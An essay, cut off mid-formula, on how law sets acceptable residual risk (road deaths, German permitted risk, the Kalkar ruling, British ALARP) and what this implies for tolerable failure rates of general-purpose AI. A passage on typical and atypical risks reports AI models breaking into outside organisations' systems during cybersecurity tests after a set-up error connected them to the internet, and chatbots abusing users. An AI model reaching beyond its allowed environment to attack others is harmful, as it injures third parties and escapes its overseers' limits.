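# Acceptable Residual Risk in Law and Tolerable Failure Rates for Deployed AI

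## What it means for the law to accept a risk

Acceptable residual risk is the danger that the law allows to remain in an activity after everyone involved has taken the legally required precautions. Road traffic is a familiar example. An estimated 36,640 people died in motor vehicle crashes in the United States in 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). The World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) gives a worldwide figure of 1.16 million for the same year. The yearly US toll has stayed between 32,744 and 43,230 since 2014. Driving remains lawful even though anyone can predict, to within a few thousand, how many Americans will die on the road next year.

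Road deaths are nearly certain because a small risk is repeated over a huge number of trips. The United States has 1.10 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A motorist who drives 10,000 miles a year would take 10,000 years to cover that distance. Almost every trip ends safely, but Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, enough for even this low rate to produce tens of thousands of deaths. Legislators know this when they license drivers and pay for highways.

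Britain's Health and Safety Executive prefers to call an accepted risk "tolerable" in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the agency regulates dangers from work. A tolerable risk is one that society as a whole will live with for the sake of certain benefits, confident that it is worth taking and properly controlled. Not everyone exposed to it would necessarily agree to it.

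### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, such as a tank of flammable liquid. HSE treats the storage of the liquid as the hazard because this draws attention to things people can change, such as by keeping less of the liquid on site or switching to a safer one, though the liquid itself is arguably the true hazard.

Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the word this way, following an international safety standard. Business standards often use it more loosely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the general standard for organisations defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. The narrower sense is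 more useful here because it separates the risk of an activity from its benefits, which are the reason somebody might accept that risk.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after people have taken all the required precautions. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act, which Koessler and colleagues quote, requires that the residual risk of a high-risk AI system be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall.

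Accident totals alone do not measure how much harm the law has accepted. The 36,640 American deaths, for example, are not the residual risk of driving. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a press release of November 2026, estimates 16,750 deaths for the first half of that year and names reckless and impaired driving among the leading causes. Drunk driving is illegal, so the deaths it causes come from a breach of the precautions the law requires. The residual risk is the smaller toll that would remain if every driver were sober, licensed and within the speed limit.

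Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills or harms a given exposed person. A total of 36,640 deaths in a population of roughly 340 million gives an average individual risk of about 1 in 9,300 a year. An average can conceal higher risks for some people. HSE reports that in the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide was 1 in 1,510,000 across the population of Great Britain, but higher for tenants whose landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks. HSE therefore usually calculates the risk to a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it.

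Societal risk is the chance of a single event that harms many people at once. Suppose a chemical store stands beside a housing estate of 1,000 residents, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 100 of them. Each resident's individual risk is 1/10,000 × 100/1,000, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Now suppose 1,000 people in different towns each have a heater with a separate 1 in 100,000 chance a year of killing its owner. The individual risk and the expected number of deaths, one per century, are the same in both cases. But the store could kill 100 people at once, which the heaters almost certainly would not. Road deaths are similar to the heater deaths, since about a hundred Americans die on the roads each day, mostly in separate crashes.

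### Statistical and identified victims

Statistical victims are people who will come to harm, such as the Americans who will die on the road next year. We can estimate how many there will be, but nobody knows who they are when the decision is made. An identified victim is a particular person already known to be in grave danger.

Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* compares saving one identified person with reducing the risk to many, using the example of a collapsed mine. One miner is trapped and will die without a costly rescue. The same money could pay for safety improvements that would cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point. Since 100 × 0.01 = 1, either choice saves about one life in expectation. Many people feel a strong pull towards the rescue, which is a little puzzling, because without the improvements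 we can expect another miner to end up in the same position later.

According to Stefánsson, the public and policymakers tend to favour the identified person, while philosophers disagree about whether they should. Some hold that only the expected number of lives saved matters. Stefánsson defends the rescue because a given gain in someone's chance of survival has more moral value when the initial chance was lower. On this view, taking one miner from almost certain death to almost certain survival outweighs a hundred small gains for people who were likely to live anyway. It is unclear how strong the public's preference is, and recent large experiments on charitable donations have found little or no sign of it.

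The law treats a small risk spread across many people differently from a known danger to one person. It allows people to drive, although driving exposes a very large number of people to a small chance of harm each, but it doesn't excuse a motorist who sees a child in the road and keeps going. Institutions also consider victims at different times. A regulator setting a speed limit considers future deaths without knowing who will die, while a court sees one injured person after the event, when the precaution that would have saved that person is likely to look like a small burden.

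Statistical deaths also differ in how predictable their number is. A hazard that kills ten people every year has the same expected toll as one with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton‐Barratt (2017), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, argue that societies usually take more care to prevent deaths whose number they can predict. HSE, by contrast, describes the public as more averse to hazards that could kill many people at once, and more likely to insist on strict regulation of them. Both may be right if demand for protection peaks after a disaster and fades before the next one.

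### Four separate questions

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to ask his students to consider a bargain, which Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints from his 1985 book. An evil deity offers society any gift it likes, as long as the gift does not save lives. In return, a thousand young people chosen at random by the deity will die horribly each year. Nearly all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which at the time killed about 55,000 people a year.

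One difference is that the deity has fixed the number of deaths, so society can only accept or refuse his offer. A legislature that accepts the risk of cars can still decide how many deaths would be too many, what drivers and manufacturers must do to reduce them, and who should pay for the injuries that still happen. People often confuse these questions and treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

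The easiest question to settle is usually whether an activity may take place at all, and the answer is usually yes. HSE lists only a handful of outright bans in British workplace law. Regulations of 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns from solid to vapour, because exposure to it was so hard to control. A ban on employing people under 18 in certain lead-smelting and battery work is based more on public concern about young workers than on any calculation.

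Deciding how much risk is too much requires a ceiling, and American roads do not have one. Yearly deaths rose by 19 per cent between 2019 and 2021, from 36,355 to 43,230, and no number of deaths would have required driving to stop. Aviation does have a ceiling. Koessler and colleagues cite the American standard for aircraft, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

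How much effort must go into reducing a risk depends on what precautions cost and what they achieve, and a regulator can ask about this at any level of danger. The British gas figures show why this question needs to be treated separately from the level of risk. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,510,000 is very low, but HSE still took enforcement action over the landlords because the checks they were avoiding were simple. Conversely, an operator may have taken every precaution worth its cost and still leave workers in more danger than anyone should have to face. HSE criticises decisions based purely on costs and benefits because they set no upper limit on risk.

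Who pays for the harm that remains is a separate question, which specialists long neglected. In the 1960s Vickrey, in *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance*, put the yearly cost of American traffic accidents at between $8 billion and more than $12 billion, about as much as it cost to provide the roads. Much effort had gone into dividing the cost of highways among classes of traffic, but economists had paid little attention to how the cost of accidents should be divided. Deciding who pays does not settle any of the earlier questions. A company that compensates every victim in full may still be running something too dangerous to allow, and a pedestrian injured by a careful driver has hospital bills even though nobody did anything wrong.

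Legal systems have developed different devices for these questions.

| Device | Question it mainly answers | The answer in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted risk (German criminal law) | May the activity take place? | Yes; a person who takes due care is not criminally liable for the harm that remains |
| ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable" (British safety law) | How much effort must go into reducing the risk? | Keep going until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth |
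| Tolerability of risk framework (HSE) | How much risk is too much? | Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable; those below it must still satisfy ALARP |
| Comparison with the activity replaced | How much risk is too much? | No more than the older way of doing the same thing |
| No-fault compensation (vaccine injuries, for example) | Who pays for the harm that remains? | A scheme pays injured people without proof that anyone did wrong |

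The divisions overlap somewhat. Permitted risk depends on due care, so it also concerns effort, and HSE's framework includes ALARP. But none of the five covers all four questions.

### General-purpose AI

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task and was not built for one defined use. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. One person may ask a chatbot to translate a lease, another to explain a blood test, and a third to write the software for an online shop. Ziosi and colleagues take their definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which stresses that such systems get their range of abilities by learning patterns from large amounts of data.

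Software that reads mammograms, by contrast, has one job. Its maker can define that job, test the software on scans where doctors already know the diagnosis, and report how many tumours it missed. Safety standards assume that makers can do something like this, since an early step is to state the product's intended use. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most existing risk management standards for AI were written for such narrow systems.

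More than a billion people now use AI. A chatbot composes each answer from learned patterns, and users can type anything, so developers cannot check every case beforehand. They can make harmful answers rarer, but they cannot promise that there will be none. Suppose a billion people each send one request a day and one answer in ten million does some harm. That would be 100 harmful answers a day, or 36,500 a year. Real rates are hard to measure, and most such harms would be far less serious than a death. But as with road travel, even a very low rate of harm adds up to many cases when the volume is so large.

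Some of these harms are of the other type, a single event with many victims. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system and so accepts a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that a malicious actor will obtain a biological weapon by following the system's instructions. They argue that any company deciding whether to release a system accepts some level of risk, even if no one there has written down a figure. In 2024 they found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but left open whether to define them by estimates of risk, model capabilities or something else. Any such limit involves weighing harm to some people against benefits to others, and Koessler and colleagues consider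 regulators the most legitimate bodies to set it.

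## Permitted risk in German criminal law

A sober driver who keeps to the speed limit and watches the road may still kill a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Under the German doctrine of permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*), the driver has caused the death but committed no crime. The German criminal code doesn't mention the doctrine. Legal scholars developed it over about 150 years and still disagree about what kind of rule it is and whether criminal law needs it.

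### From factory accidents to social adequacy

The doctrine grew out of industrial accidents. In the late 19th century the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest ordinary court, decided many cases of negligent killing and injury in industrial plants. Most of them arose because the plants lacked proper protective equipment and technical safeguards. Those cases were fairly simple, since the employers could have done better. It was harder to decide what to do when the operator of a mine or railway took proper care and people still died. According to one account, which is hard to confirm, a Munich appeal court ruled in 1861 that running a railway was unlawful because of its dangers. By the end of the century lawyers broadly accepted that society would have to tolerate some danger if it wanted the new machines.

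Carl Ludwig von Bar described the problem in 1871 without naming it. He wrote that some dangerous businesses meet essential needs, yet statistics show that over a long enough period they will injure and kill a certain number of people. In 1895 Alexander Löffler proposed allowing such risks only if the public interest in the activity outweighed the danger. Karl Binding, who developed the concept of permitted risk in 1919, argued that if the only way to avoid a risk is to give up a useful activity altogether, nobody should blame the people who carry it on.

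An activity can satisfy Binding's condition but fail Löffler's weighing. It might be of some use and carry a danger that no precaution can remove, but still do more harm than good. Modern accounts of the doctrine usually require both conditions.

In 1939, Hans Welzel described permitted risk as a special case of social adequacy, the idea that conduct within the accepted order of social life is not a criminal wrong. The standard example of social adequacy is a New Year's gift to the postman, which nobody treats as a bribe even though section 331 of the German Criminal Code forbids officials to accept benefits. For Welzel, permitted risk differed from other socially adequate conduct mainly in putting other people in more danger. He thought that a legal system that tried to prevent every danger would turn the world into something like a museum.

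Welzel at first thought that socially adequate conduct fell outside the definition of an offence, but he later treated social adequacy as a justification for conduct inside the definition. A more basic criticism is that nobody can say precisely what the accepted order of social life includes. A theory based purely on custom also has trouble excluding terrible practices that some communities have got used to, such as honour killings. Many scholars prefer to interpret each offence in light of the interest it protects.

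In 1985, Manfred Maiwald suggested a way to distinguish social adequacy from permitted risk. Social adequacy is a reason for accepting a risk, namely that society has come to live with it, while permitted risk is only the conclusion that the law allows the risky conduct under certain conditions.

### The test, step by step

Suppose a valve fails at a chemical plant and the escaping gas kills a passer-by. A prosecutor considers whether to charge the plant's manager with negligent killing.

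The manager of a dangerous chemical plant does nothing wrong merely by running it, because making chemicals is lawful and people want the products. German scholars mostly regard the decision to permit such plants as a political one for the legislature. The permission covers only the plant's operation under the conditions in its licence, and it doesn't excuse every offence that somebody might commit there.

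The danger must also be unavoidable, meaning that nobody could remove it without giving up the activity. If the plant could have made the same product just as well with a harmless gas, the manager created an unnecessary risk, and the usefulness of the product would be no defence.

In most cases, the risk is permitted only if the manager has taken all reasonable precautions, such as following the safety rules, maintaining the valve and keeping up with new knowledge about how valves fail. Anyone with special expertise must use it. A manufacturer's duty continues after the sale, and may include monitoring the product in use and recalling it if necessary. Greater danger requires greater precautions, but not measures that would be an unreasonable burden.

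If the manager has done all this, the law does not punish them for the death. Eric Hilgendorf, a German criminal lawyer who writes about robots and automated driving, holds that the permission covers the resulting harm as well as the risk. Otherwise it would be of little use to anyone whose activity is certain to hurt somebody eventually.

*Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht* (Fateh-Moghadam 2019), an article on criminal responsibility for new technology, gives a deeper reason. Punishment confirms that a rule still holds after someone has broken it. A person who does only what the law permits has broken no rule, so punishment would have nothing to confirm. Liability without fault would therefore be out of place in criminal law, though it is sensible in civil law.

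The steps give less guidance than they seem to. Diethelm Kienapfel objected in 1966 that "permitted risk" is only a conclusion that a court can state after it has decided that nobody was negligent. Maiwald similarly called the doctrine a formal description of how much care a person must take to avoid the charge of negligence. If they are right, the doctrine explains why a careful manager is not punished, but the manager cannot use it to work out how often to inspect the valve. The manager needs other sources for that, such as safety regulations, technical standards or earlier cases.

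A defendant who broke the rules may also escape punishment. In a case that German textbooks often use, a truck driver overtakes a cyclist too closely, and the cyclist swerves under the truck and dies. The cyclist is drunk and would certainly have died in the same way even if the driver had kept the legal distance. The driver is not liable for the death, because the breach of duty made no difference to it.

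Scholars disagree about what should happen if keeping the legal distance *might* have saved the cyclist. On the prevailing view, the court must give the driver the benefit of the doubt and acquit. Claus Roxin argued for conviction, reasoning that the driver had raised the danger above the permitted level and the cyclist had died of that greater danger. His opponents reply that this convicts people of killing when the court has established only that they endangered someone.

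The disagreement matters for AI because doubts of this kind could be very common. Suppose a developer skips a safety test and the system later injures someone. To convict on the prevailing view, a court would have to establish how the system would have behaved if the developer had done the test and acted on the result. Fateh-Moghadam points out that this is especially hard with machine learning, since nobody can fully trace how such a system reaches its decisions. A careless developer might be acquitted for that reason alone. Fateh-Moghadam doesn't think this calls for special rules, because prosecutors face similar difficulties with medical negligence and few people consider the resulting gaps in liability intolerable.

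### The dispute over its legal nature

German criminal lawyers examine a case in stages, asking first whether the conduct fits the definition of an offence, then whether it was unlawful, and then whether the person was to blame. They agree that a permitted risk leads to no criminal liability but disagree about which stage rules it out.

The prevailing view is that permitted risk limits the duty of care. A driver who took the care the law requires was not negligent, and so did not commit negligent killing.

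Roxin and others treat permitted risk as part of objective imputation. Under this theory, a harmful result counts as someone's doing only if that person created an unpermitted risk and that risk led to the harm. The careful driver created only a permitted risk, so in law the pedestrian's death is an accident and not the driver's doing. The two views lead to the same verdict in ordinary negligence cases.

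The two accounts of permitted risk can differ when the defendant expected the harm. A carmaker that sells millions of cars knows that some of them will kill people. If permitted risk only limits the duty of care in negligence, it is not obvious why the carmaker's knowledge doesn't amount to an intention to kill. Objective imputation avoids the problem because, if the carmaker created no unpermitted risk, no killing can be attributed to it, whatever it knew. Urs Kindhäuser is among those who resist extending the doctrine to intentional crimes. He argues that taking care answers an accusation of inattention, but that someone who could avoid a harm, sees that it is probable and deliberately causes it has breached a duty anyway. Welzel had worried as early as 1939 that clever criminals might disguise their plans as permitted risks.

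A third group, more common in older scholarship, regards permitted risk as a justification, like self-defence. This classification matters most to the victim, because a justification gives a person the right to do what would otherwise be wrong, and the victim must tolerate it. Suppose a delivery robot is about to run into a pedestrian, although its operator has maintained and supervised it with all due care, and the pedestrian kicks it over and breaks it. If permitted risk were a justification, the pedestrian would have had a duty to tolerate the collision and could not plead self-defence or necessity for breaking the robot. This result is hard to accept and is one of the main arguments against the justification view. On the other views, the operator escapes punishment but has no right to let the robot run into people.

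Slovakia is one of the few countries to have put the doctrine into its criminal code, and Slovak scholars do read it as a justification. Section 27 of the 2005 code protects people who carry out a socially beneficial activity in production or research. They must act in line with current knowledge, and there must be no way to achieve the expected benefit without endangering an interest the code protects. The defence fails if the result is clearly out of proportion to the risk, or if the activity clearly conflicts with binding regulations, the public interest, the principles of humanity or good morals.

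The Slovak section puts into law most of the steps that German scholars describe, but a statute can settle little in a few lines. A court applying it to an AI laboratory would still have to decide what counts as a social benefit and how much risk is clearly out of proportion to that benefit.

### How much risk the law permits

Bernd Schünemann offered a way to set the permitted level in 1975. He sorted activities into four classes according to their importance to society.

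| Class of activity | Example | Danger that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Luxury | Walking a predator in public | None; even a slight danger is negligent |
| Socially common | Walking a dog in public | A small one, which other people can manage with ordinary caution |
| Socially beneficial | Motor traffic | A moderate one, even though other people cannot protect themselves from it |
| Socially essential | Railways | A larger one, if further safety measures are impossible or would make the activity unworkable |

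Most people would accept the scheme's premise that an ambulance on its way to an emergency may create more danger than a teenager showing off in a sports car. But the scheme works best for activities that clearly belong in one class. Boxing and motor racing are hard to classify, since both can kill and neither is essential. Günther Jakobs, another German criminal theorist, suggested that the law allows some such activities mainly because people have done them for so long.

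Schömig built a more detailed scheme on the same foundation in 2023. It begins with a matrix that combines the extent of the possible damage with its probability. The extent depends on the interest at stake and, for non-financial harms, on whether the damage is reversible.

| Extent of damage | Low probability | Medium probability | High probability | Uncertain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
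| Large | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Low | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Uncertain | Medium | High | Unacceptable | Uncertain |

The level of risk must then be weighed against the value of the activity, for which Schömig uses four classes similar to Schünemann's. Risk and value together determine how much care the law should require.

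For example, a driverless shuttle bus on a public road could kill someone in a collision, so the extent of the possible damage is large. Even if extensive testing has shown that a collision is unlikely, the matrix classifies the risk as high. Under a version of the scheme with stricter duties for AI, a socially useful activity with a high risk requires increased care, up to the limit of what is technically possible. The operator may therefore run the bus, but only with more safeguards than an ordinary vehicle would need.

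Now suppose the bus is new and nobody knows how likely a fatal collision is. The risk moves from "high" to "unacceptable", and the operator may not run the bus unless it can reduce either the likelihood or the severity of the harm. When the possible damage is large, an unknown probability has the same consequence as a high one. The rule is demanding for any new technology, and the operator could satisfy it only by gathering evidence somewhere safer than a public road.

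Schömig thinks that fixed classes are better than a bare duty to be careful, because they indicate how much care is necessary. They might also restrain judges who lack technical knowledge and overestimate the dangers of anything new. That seems plausible, but the matrix uses words rather than numbers, so two judges could agree on every fact about the shuttle bus and still put it in different cells. For example, it is unclear whether one fatal collision in ten million miles is a low or a medium probability.

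### Kalkar and the refusal to set a number

The best-known German ruling on residual risk is the Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), on nuclear power. It is a constitutional case, but criminal lawyers draw on it because the court had to explain how the state can license an activity that might kill a great many people.

In December 1972 the authorities issued a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. Under section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, an operator could get a licence only by taking every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The state's higher administrative court thought this standard was too vague for a technology with such grave implications, and that parliament had to set more concrete criteria.

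The German Constitutional Court disagreed. Only parliament could decide whether Germany should use nuclear energy, because the decision deeply affected citizens' rights and lives. But parliament had made that decision when it passed the act, and did not also have to specify every kind of risk or how much of it was acceptable. It could leave this to the licensing authorities, which were better able to keep adjusting safety measures as knowledge improved.

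The judges compared three ways of tying a law to technical progress. A statute can refer to generally recognised technical rules. A court then only has to find out what most practitioners think, but such rules lag behind new developments. Referring to the state of the art avoids some of this delay but makes the facts harder to establish. The Atomic Energy Act went further by referring to existing scientific knowledge. The court approved of this because the standard would become stricter as science advanced. It thought fixed rules "would be regression at the expense of safety".

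On residual risk, the court held that the authorities may grant a licence even if they cannot rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and it must be lower the more serious the harm would be. The court treated the uncertainty that remains once harm is practically impossible as a socially adequate burden that all citizens have to bear. This reasoning links the case to Welzel's theory. If new dangers emerged, parliament would have a duty to reconsider its decision.

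In Kalkar, the court decided who should set the acceptable level of nuclear risk and required them to keep reviewing it. It never named a level itself, although the ruling is sometimes read as approving one. The ruling therefore supports a process for setting a failure threshold for AI, but not a specific figure. It also depends on being able to show that a disaster is practically impossible. Engineers can at least attempt this for a reactor by tracing how each component might fail, but it would be much harder for general-purpose AI.

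### The Aschaffenburg accident

A 2012 road accident near the Bavarian town of Aschaffenburg shows how the permitted level of risk can change. A driver lost consciousness, and the lane-keeping system, which steers to stop a vehicle from drifting off the road, kept the car on the road into a built-up area, where the car killed a young woman and her child. Without the system, the car might well have left the road before reaching them.

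The manufacturer had sold a device that prevents accidents in most situations but helped to cause one here. The car could not detect that its driver was unconscious. Whether the manufacturer should have made it able to do so is debatable, but the public prosecutor reportedly held that nobody could expect every vehicle to have every possible safety measure. On that view, the deaths fell within the residual risk of a useful technology.

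The answer might be different today. Many newer cars can detect that a driver has stopped responding, give warnings with lights, sounds and tugs on the seat belt, and then bring the car to a safer position. Now that this technology exists and manufacturers know about this kind of accident, a company that sold the same lane-keeping system without this safeguard would find it harder to claim that it had taken all reasonable precautions. The law therefore permits less of this risk than it did in 2012, although the physical danger is the same.

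This is attractive because each accident can make the next one less likely, though it is less comforting for the people hurt before the lesson is learned. It also means that a threshold for AI based on permitted risk would need regular revision, probably more often than the one for cars.

### Typical and atypical risks of AI

Hilgendorf has applied the doctrine to self-driving cars, which are statistically almost certain to kill people. If the manufacturer has done everything possible to minimise the harm, and the legal system has allowed the cars onto the road, their overall benefits may bring the remaining deaths within permitted risk, in which case the manufacturer is not negligent. The argument depends on knowing roughly which harms to expect, which is possible for cars because we can say what a car is for and list the usual ways driving goes wrong.

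A stricter reading of the doctrine limits it to typical risks, those people have learned from experience to associate with an activity. An escaped zoo tiger attacking a passer-by is a typical risk of keeping tigers, but the tiger spreading an infectious disease is not. For a self-driving car, an accident during a faulty lane change is a typical risk, while the car's software hacking into another computer system would be an atypical one.

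Part of the support for this reading comes from sport. A footballer who plays by the rules and accidentally breaks an opponent's leg has normally committed no crime, because broken legs are a known risk of the game. A boxer who hits an opponent after the bell has no such protection. Some cases are harder, such as that of a tennis player who suffers a brain haemorrhage after a ball strikes them on the head. Still, the basic idea is reasonable, because people cannot have accepted a danger that nobody had thought of. Without some limit of this kind, a developer who had taken all the known precautions could claim permission for any disaster.

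It takes experience to know what is typical, however, and people have little experience with a new technology. The permission is therefore narrowest in the early years, when developers are most worried about prosecution and most want to know what the law allows. Supporters of the stricter reading accept this and would keep the area free of criminal liability very small until the risks are clearer, especially where lives are at stake.

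A risk is not acceptable just because it is typical. A driverless bus might fail to recognise a child getting off and close its doors on the child's hand. One could easily see this as a typical accident for a driverless bus, but it doesn't follow that parents should put up with it because the bus crashes less often than one with a driver.

A further problem with chatbots is that the same failure can happen on very different scales. Google's Gemini once told a student "please die". In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok insulted thousands of users. Insults are probably a typical risk of chatbots by now. But a threshold that covers one abusive answer as a rare malfunction may not cover thousands at once, so it would be hard to set a single permitted level of risk for chatbots in advance.

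The example of software that hacks other systems was tested in 2026, when AI models from several leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into the computer systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were general-purpose systems, and the tests were meant to measure how well they could hack. In some cases the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

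It is hard to keep calling such a break-in atypical, at least for an AI agent that is good at hacking and can reach the internet, though it would still be bizarre for a car. What is typical of a system depends on its purpose, and a general-purpose system has no particular purpose. Whether a break-in counts as typical then depends on whether we describe the activity as "running a chatbot", "running an AI agent" or "testing a model's hacking skills", and the doctrine has no rule for choosing among these descriptions.

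As a harm becomes familiar, it becomes a better candidate for permission, because society can at least consider whether to accept it. But it also becomes more foreseeable, so developers have to do more to prevent it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over one of the break-ins, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A Californian court will not apply German criminal law, but if the allegation is correct, the company could not rely on permitted risk under that law, however typical the break-in was, because it had not taken all reasonable precautions. Connecting test environments to the internet by mistake looks like the same kind of avoidable error.

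### Victims and the missing crime

Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, raises two objections to using permitted risk for AI. Victims would have to tolerate certain harms without redress, and lawmakers would have to decide how much risk society should accept while neither AI nor its dangers were yet a normal part of life. AI use has spread quickly since then, so the second objection is somewhat weaker for everyday chatbots. It is still strong for agents that act on their own, as the break-ins suggest.

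The usual reply to the first objection is that permitted risk removes only criminal liability. A victim can still claim compensation in civil law, including under rules that make a company pay without proof of fault. Fateh-Moghadam explains that the reasoning behind such rules is that society wants the innovation, but those who profit from it should bear the cost of unforeseeable accidents, rather than the victims. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes also has a reason to consider how much of the activity to carry out, not only how carefully to do it.

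This reply is open to objection as a matter of legal principle, because it works only where a suitable civil claim exists and the victim can prove what caused the injury.

 

The same opacity that hampers a prosecutor can hamper someone suing for damages.

Sachoulidou considers another response: new endangerment offences. A legislature could make it a crime to release an AI system with unlimited capacity to learn and without sufficient safeguards, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the release caused a particular injury. But such offences might discourage useful development, and many EU member states lack the expertise to draft them well. Fateh-Moghadam would accept them only in particular fields, such as autonomous weapons or care robots without special approval.

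For everything else he relies on ordinary negligence, which he thinks covers more cases than people expect. Developers may choose the wrong model, train it on unsuitable data or evaluate its safety badly, and in most such cases they could have recognised the danger beforehand. Operators of a learning system also have duties. He compares the system to an animal, which German courts treat as a source of danger because its behaviour is unpredictable. Operators have to keep monitoring the system, although they may often trust a competent colleague to do a job properly.

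Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, would rely less on criminal law. They accept that exposing people to a somewhat unpredictable robot might reasonably count as negligent when such robots first appear. In the longer run, they would use strict licensing and civil compensation instead of punishing people merely for developing and selling robots that learn. A licensing authority would then have to decide how much danger to allow, the task the Kalkar judges left to the executive in 1978.

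## ALARP: reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate

British safety law requires anyone who creates a risk to keep reducing it until the cost of the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. This gives a plant manager deciding how often to inspect a valve a more direct answer than the German criminal law doctrine of permitted risk, which doesn't settle the question on its own. Engineers call the British standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Statutes usually say "so far as is reasonably practicable", but HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, treats the two phrases as interchangeable.

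### A rock fall and a statute

The standard comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, died when a large part of the side of an underground roadway fell on him as he walked along it. The side was very hard fireclay, unsupported by timber or lining. It fell because of a "glassy slant", a patch of slippery material that does not bind properly to the material next to it. Edwards's widow sued. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure, and an owner could escape liability only by proving that this had not been reasonably practicable.

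In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by proving "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The court added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), still quotes that remark. The Coal Board had not shown a gross disproportion, so the widow won.

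The duty therefore requires more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would, but not every precaution that is physically possible. An economist would normally advise against a precaution that costs £2 for every £1 of harm it prevents. A mine owner might still have to pay for it, because the cost, though disproportionate, may not be grossly disproportionate.

Parliament later made the phrase central to British safety law. Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees so far as is reasonably practicable, and section 3 imposes a similar duty towards others the business may endanger, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. Breaking either duty is a crime, even if nobody gets hurt.

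Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* puts the burden of proof on the accused, who must show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. In German criminal law, by contrast, doubts about whether greater care would have saved the victim usually count in the defendant's favour. In 1975 a Member of Parliament asked the government to move the burden to the prosecution, but the minister, Harold Walker, refused. He answered that defendants would already have considered what they could do to protect people, because the duty required it (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*). In *R v Davies* (2002), a defendant argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal upheld the section for a reason similar to Walker's, as the judges thought the defendant would know the relevant facts.

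### Good practice first, then everything else

Suppose a small factory keeps a tank of flammable solvent. The owner first identifies what could go wrong, such as a leak that reaches a spark. The owner then finds out what precautions the regulator expects for such tanks, perhaps a wall to contain spills, good ventilation and electrical equipment that cannot ignite vapour.

For most workplaces, good practice largely determines what the law requires. HSE defines good practice as the standards for controlling a risk that it has recognised as satisfying the law when properly applied to a relevant case. It reaches consensus on these standards through discussion with employers, unions, trade associations, suppliers and others. The factory owner may do something different only by showing that it works at least as well, and cannot use cost to justify falling below good practice.

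Good practice can be less strict than the best controls in use. If a few companies adopt stricter controls, perhaps because they promised their staff extra protection, HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce those controls elsewhere until it has evaluated and recognised them. A company may also relax a stricter standard that it set for itself. Bringing an old plant fully up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, though a partial upgrade may be. Evidence can tighten or loosen the requirement. If a hazard proves less dangerous than people thought, the regulator should accept weaker controls.

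The owner then looks for further ways to reduce the risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that could have major chemical accidents and since withdrawn, reduced this to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The factory might hold less solvent on site, switch to a less flammable one, or install a gas detector. The owner must adopt each measure unless they can show that its cost would be grossly disproportionate.

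Common sense is often enough to judge whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. In HSE's example, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be. Formal cost-benefit analysis is for harder cases, often in high-hazard industries or with new technology. It can inform the decision but not settle it alone. Operators may not use it to argue against a statutory duty or to justify a risk above the upper limit of tolerability.

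### Putting a price on a precaution

The rule for these harder cases is simple to write down. A company must adopt a measure if

C < D × B

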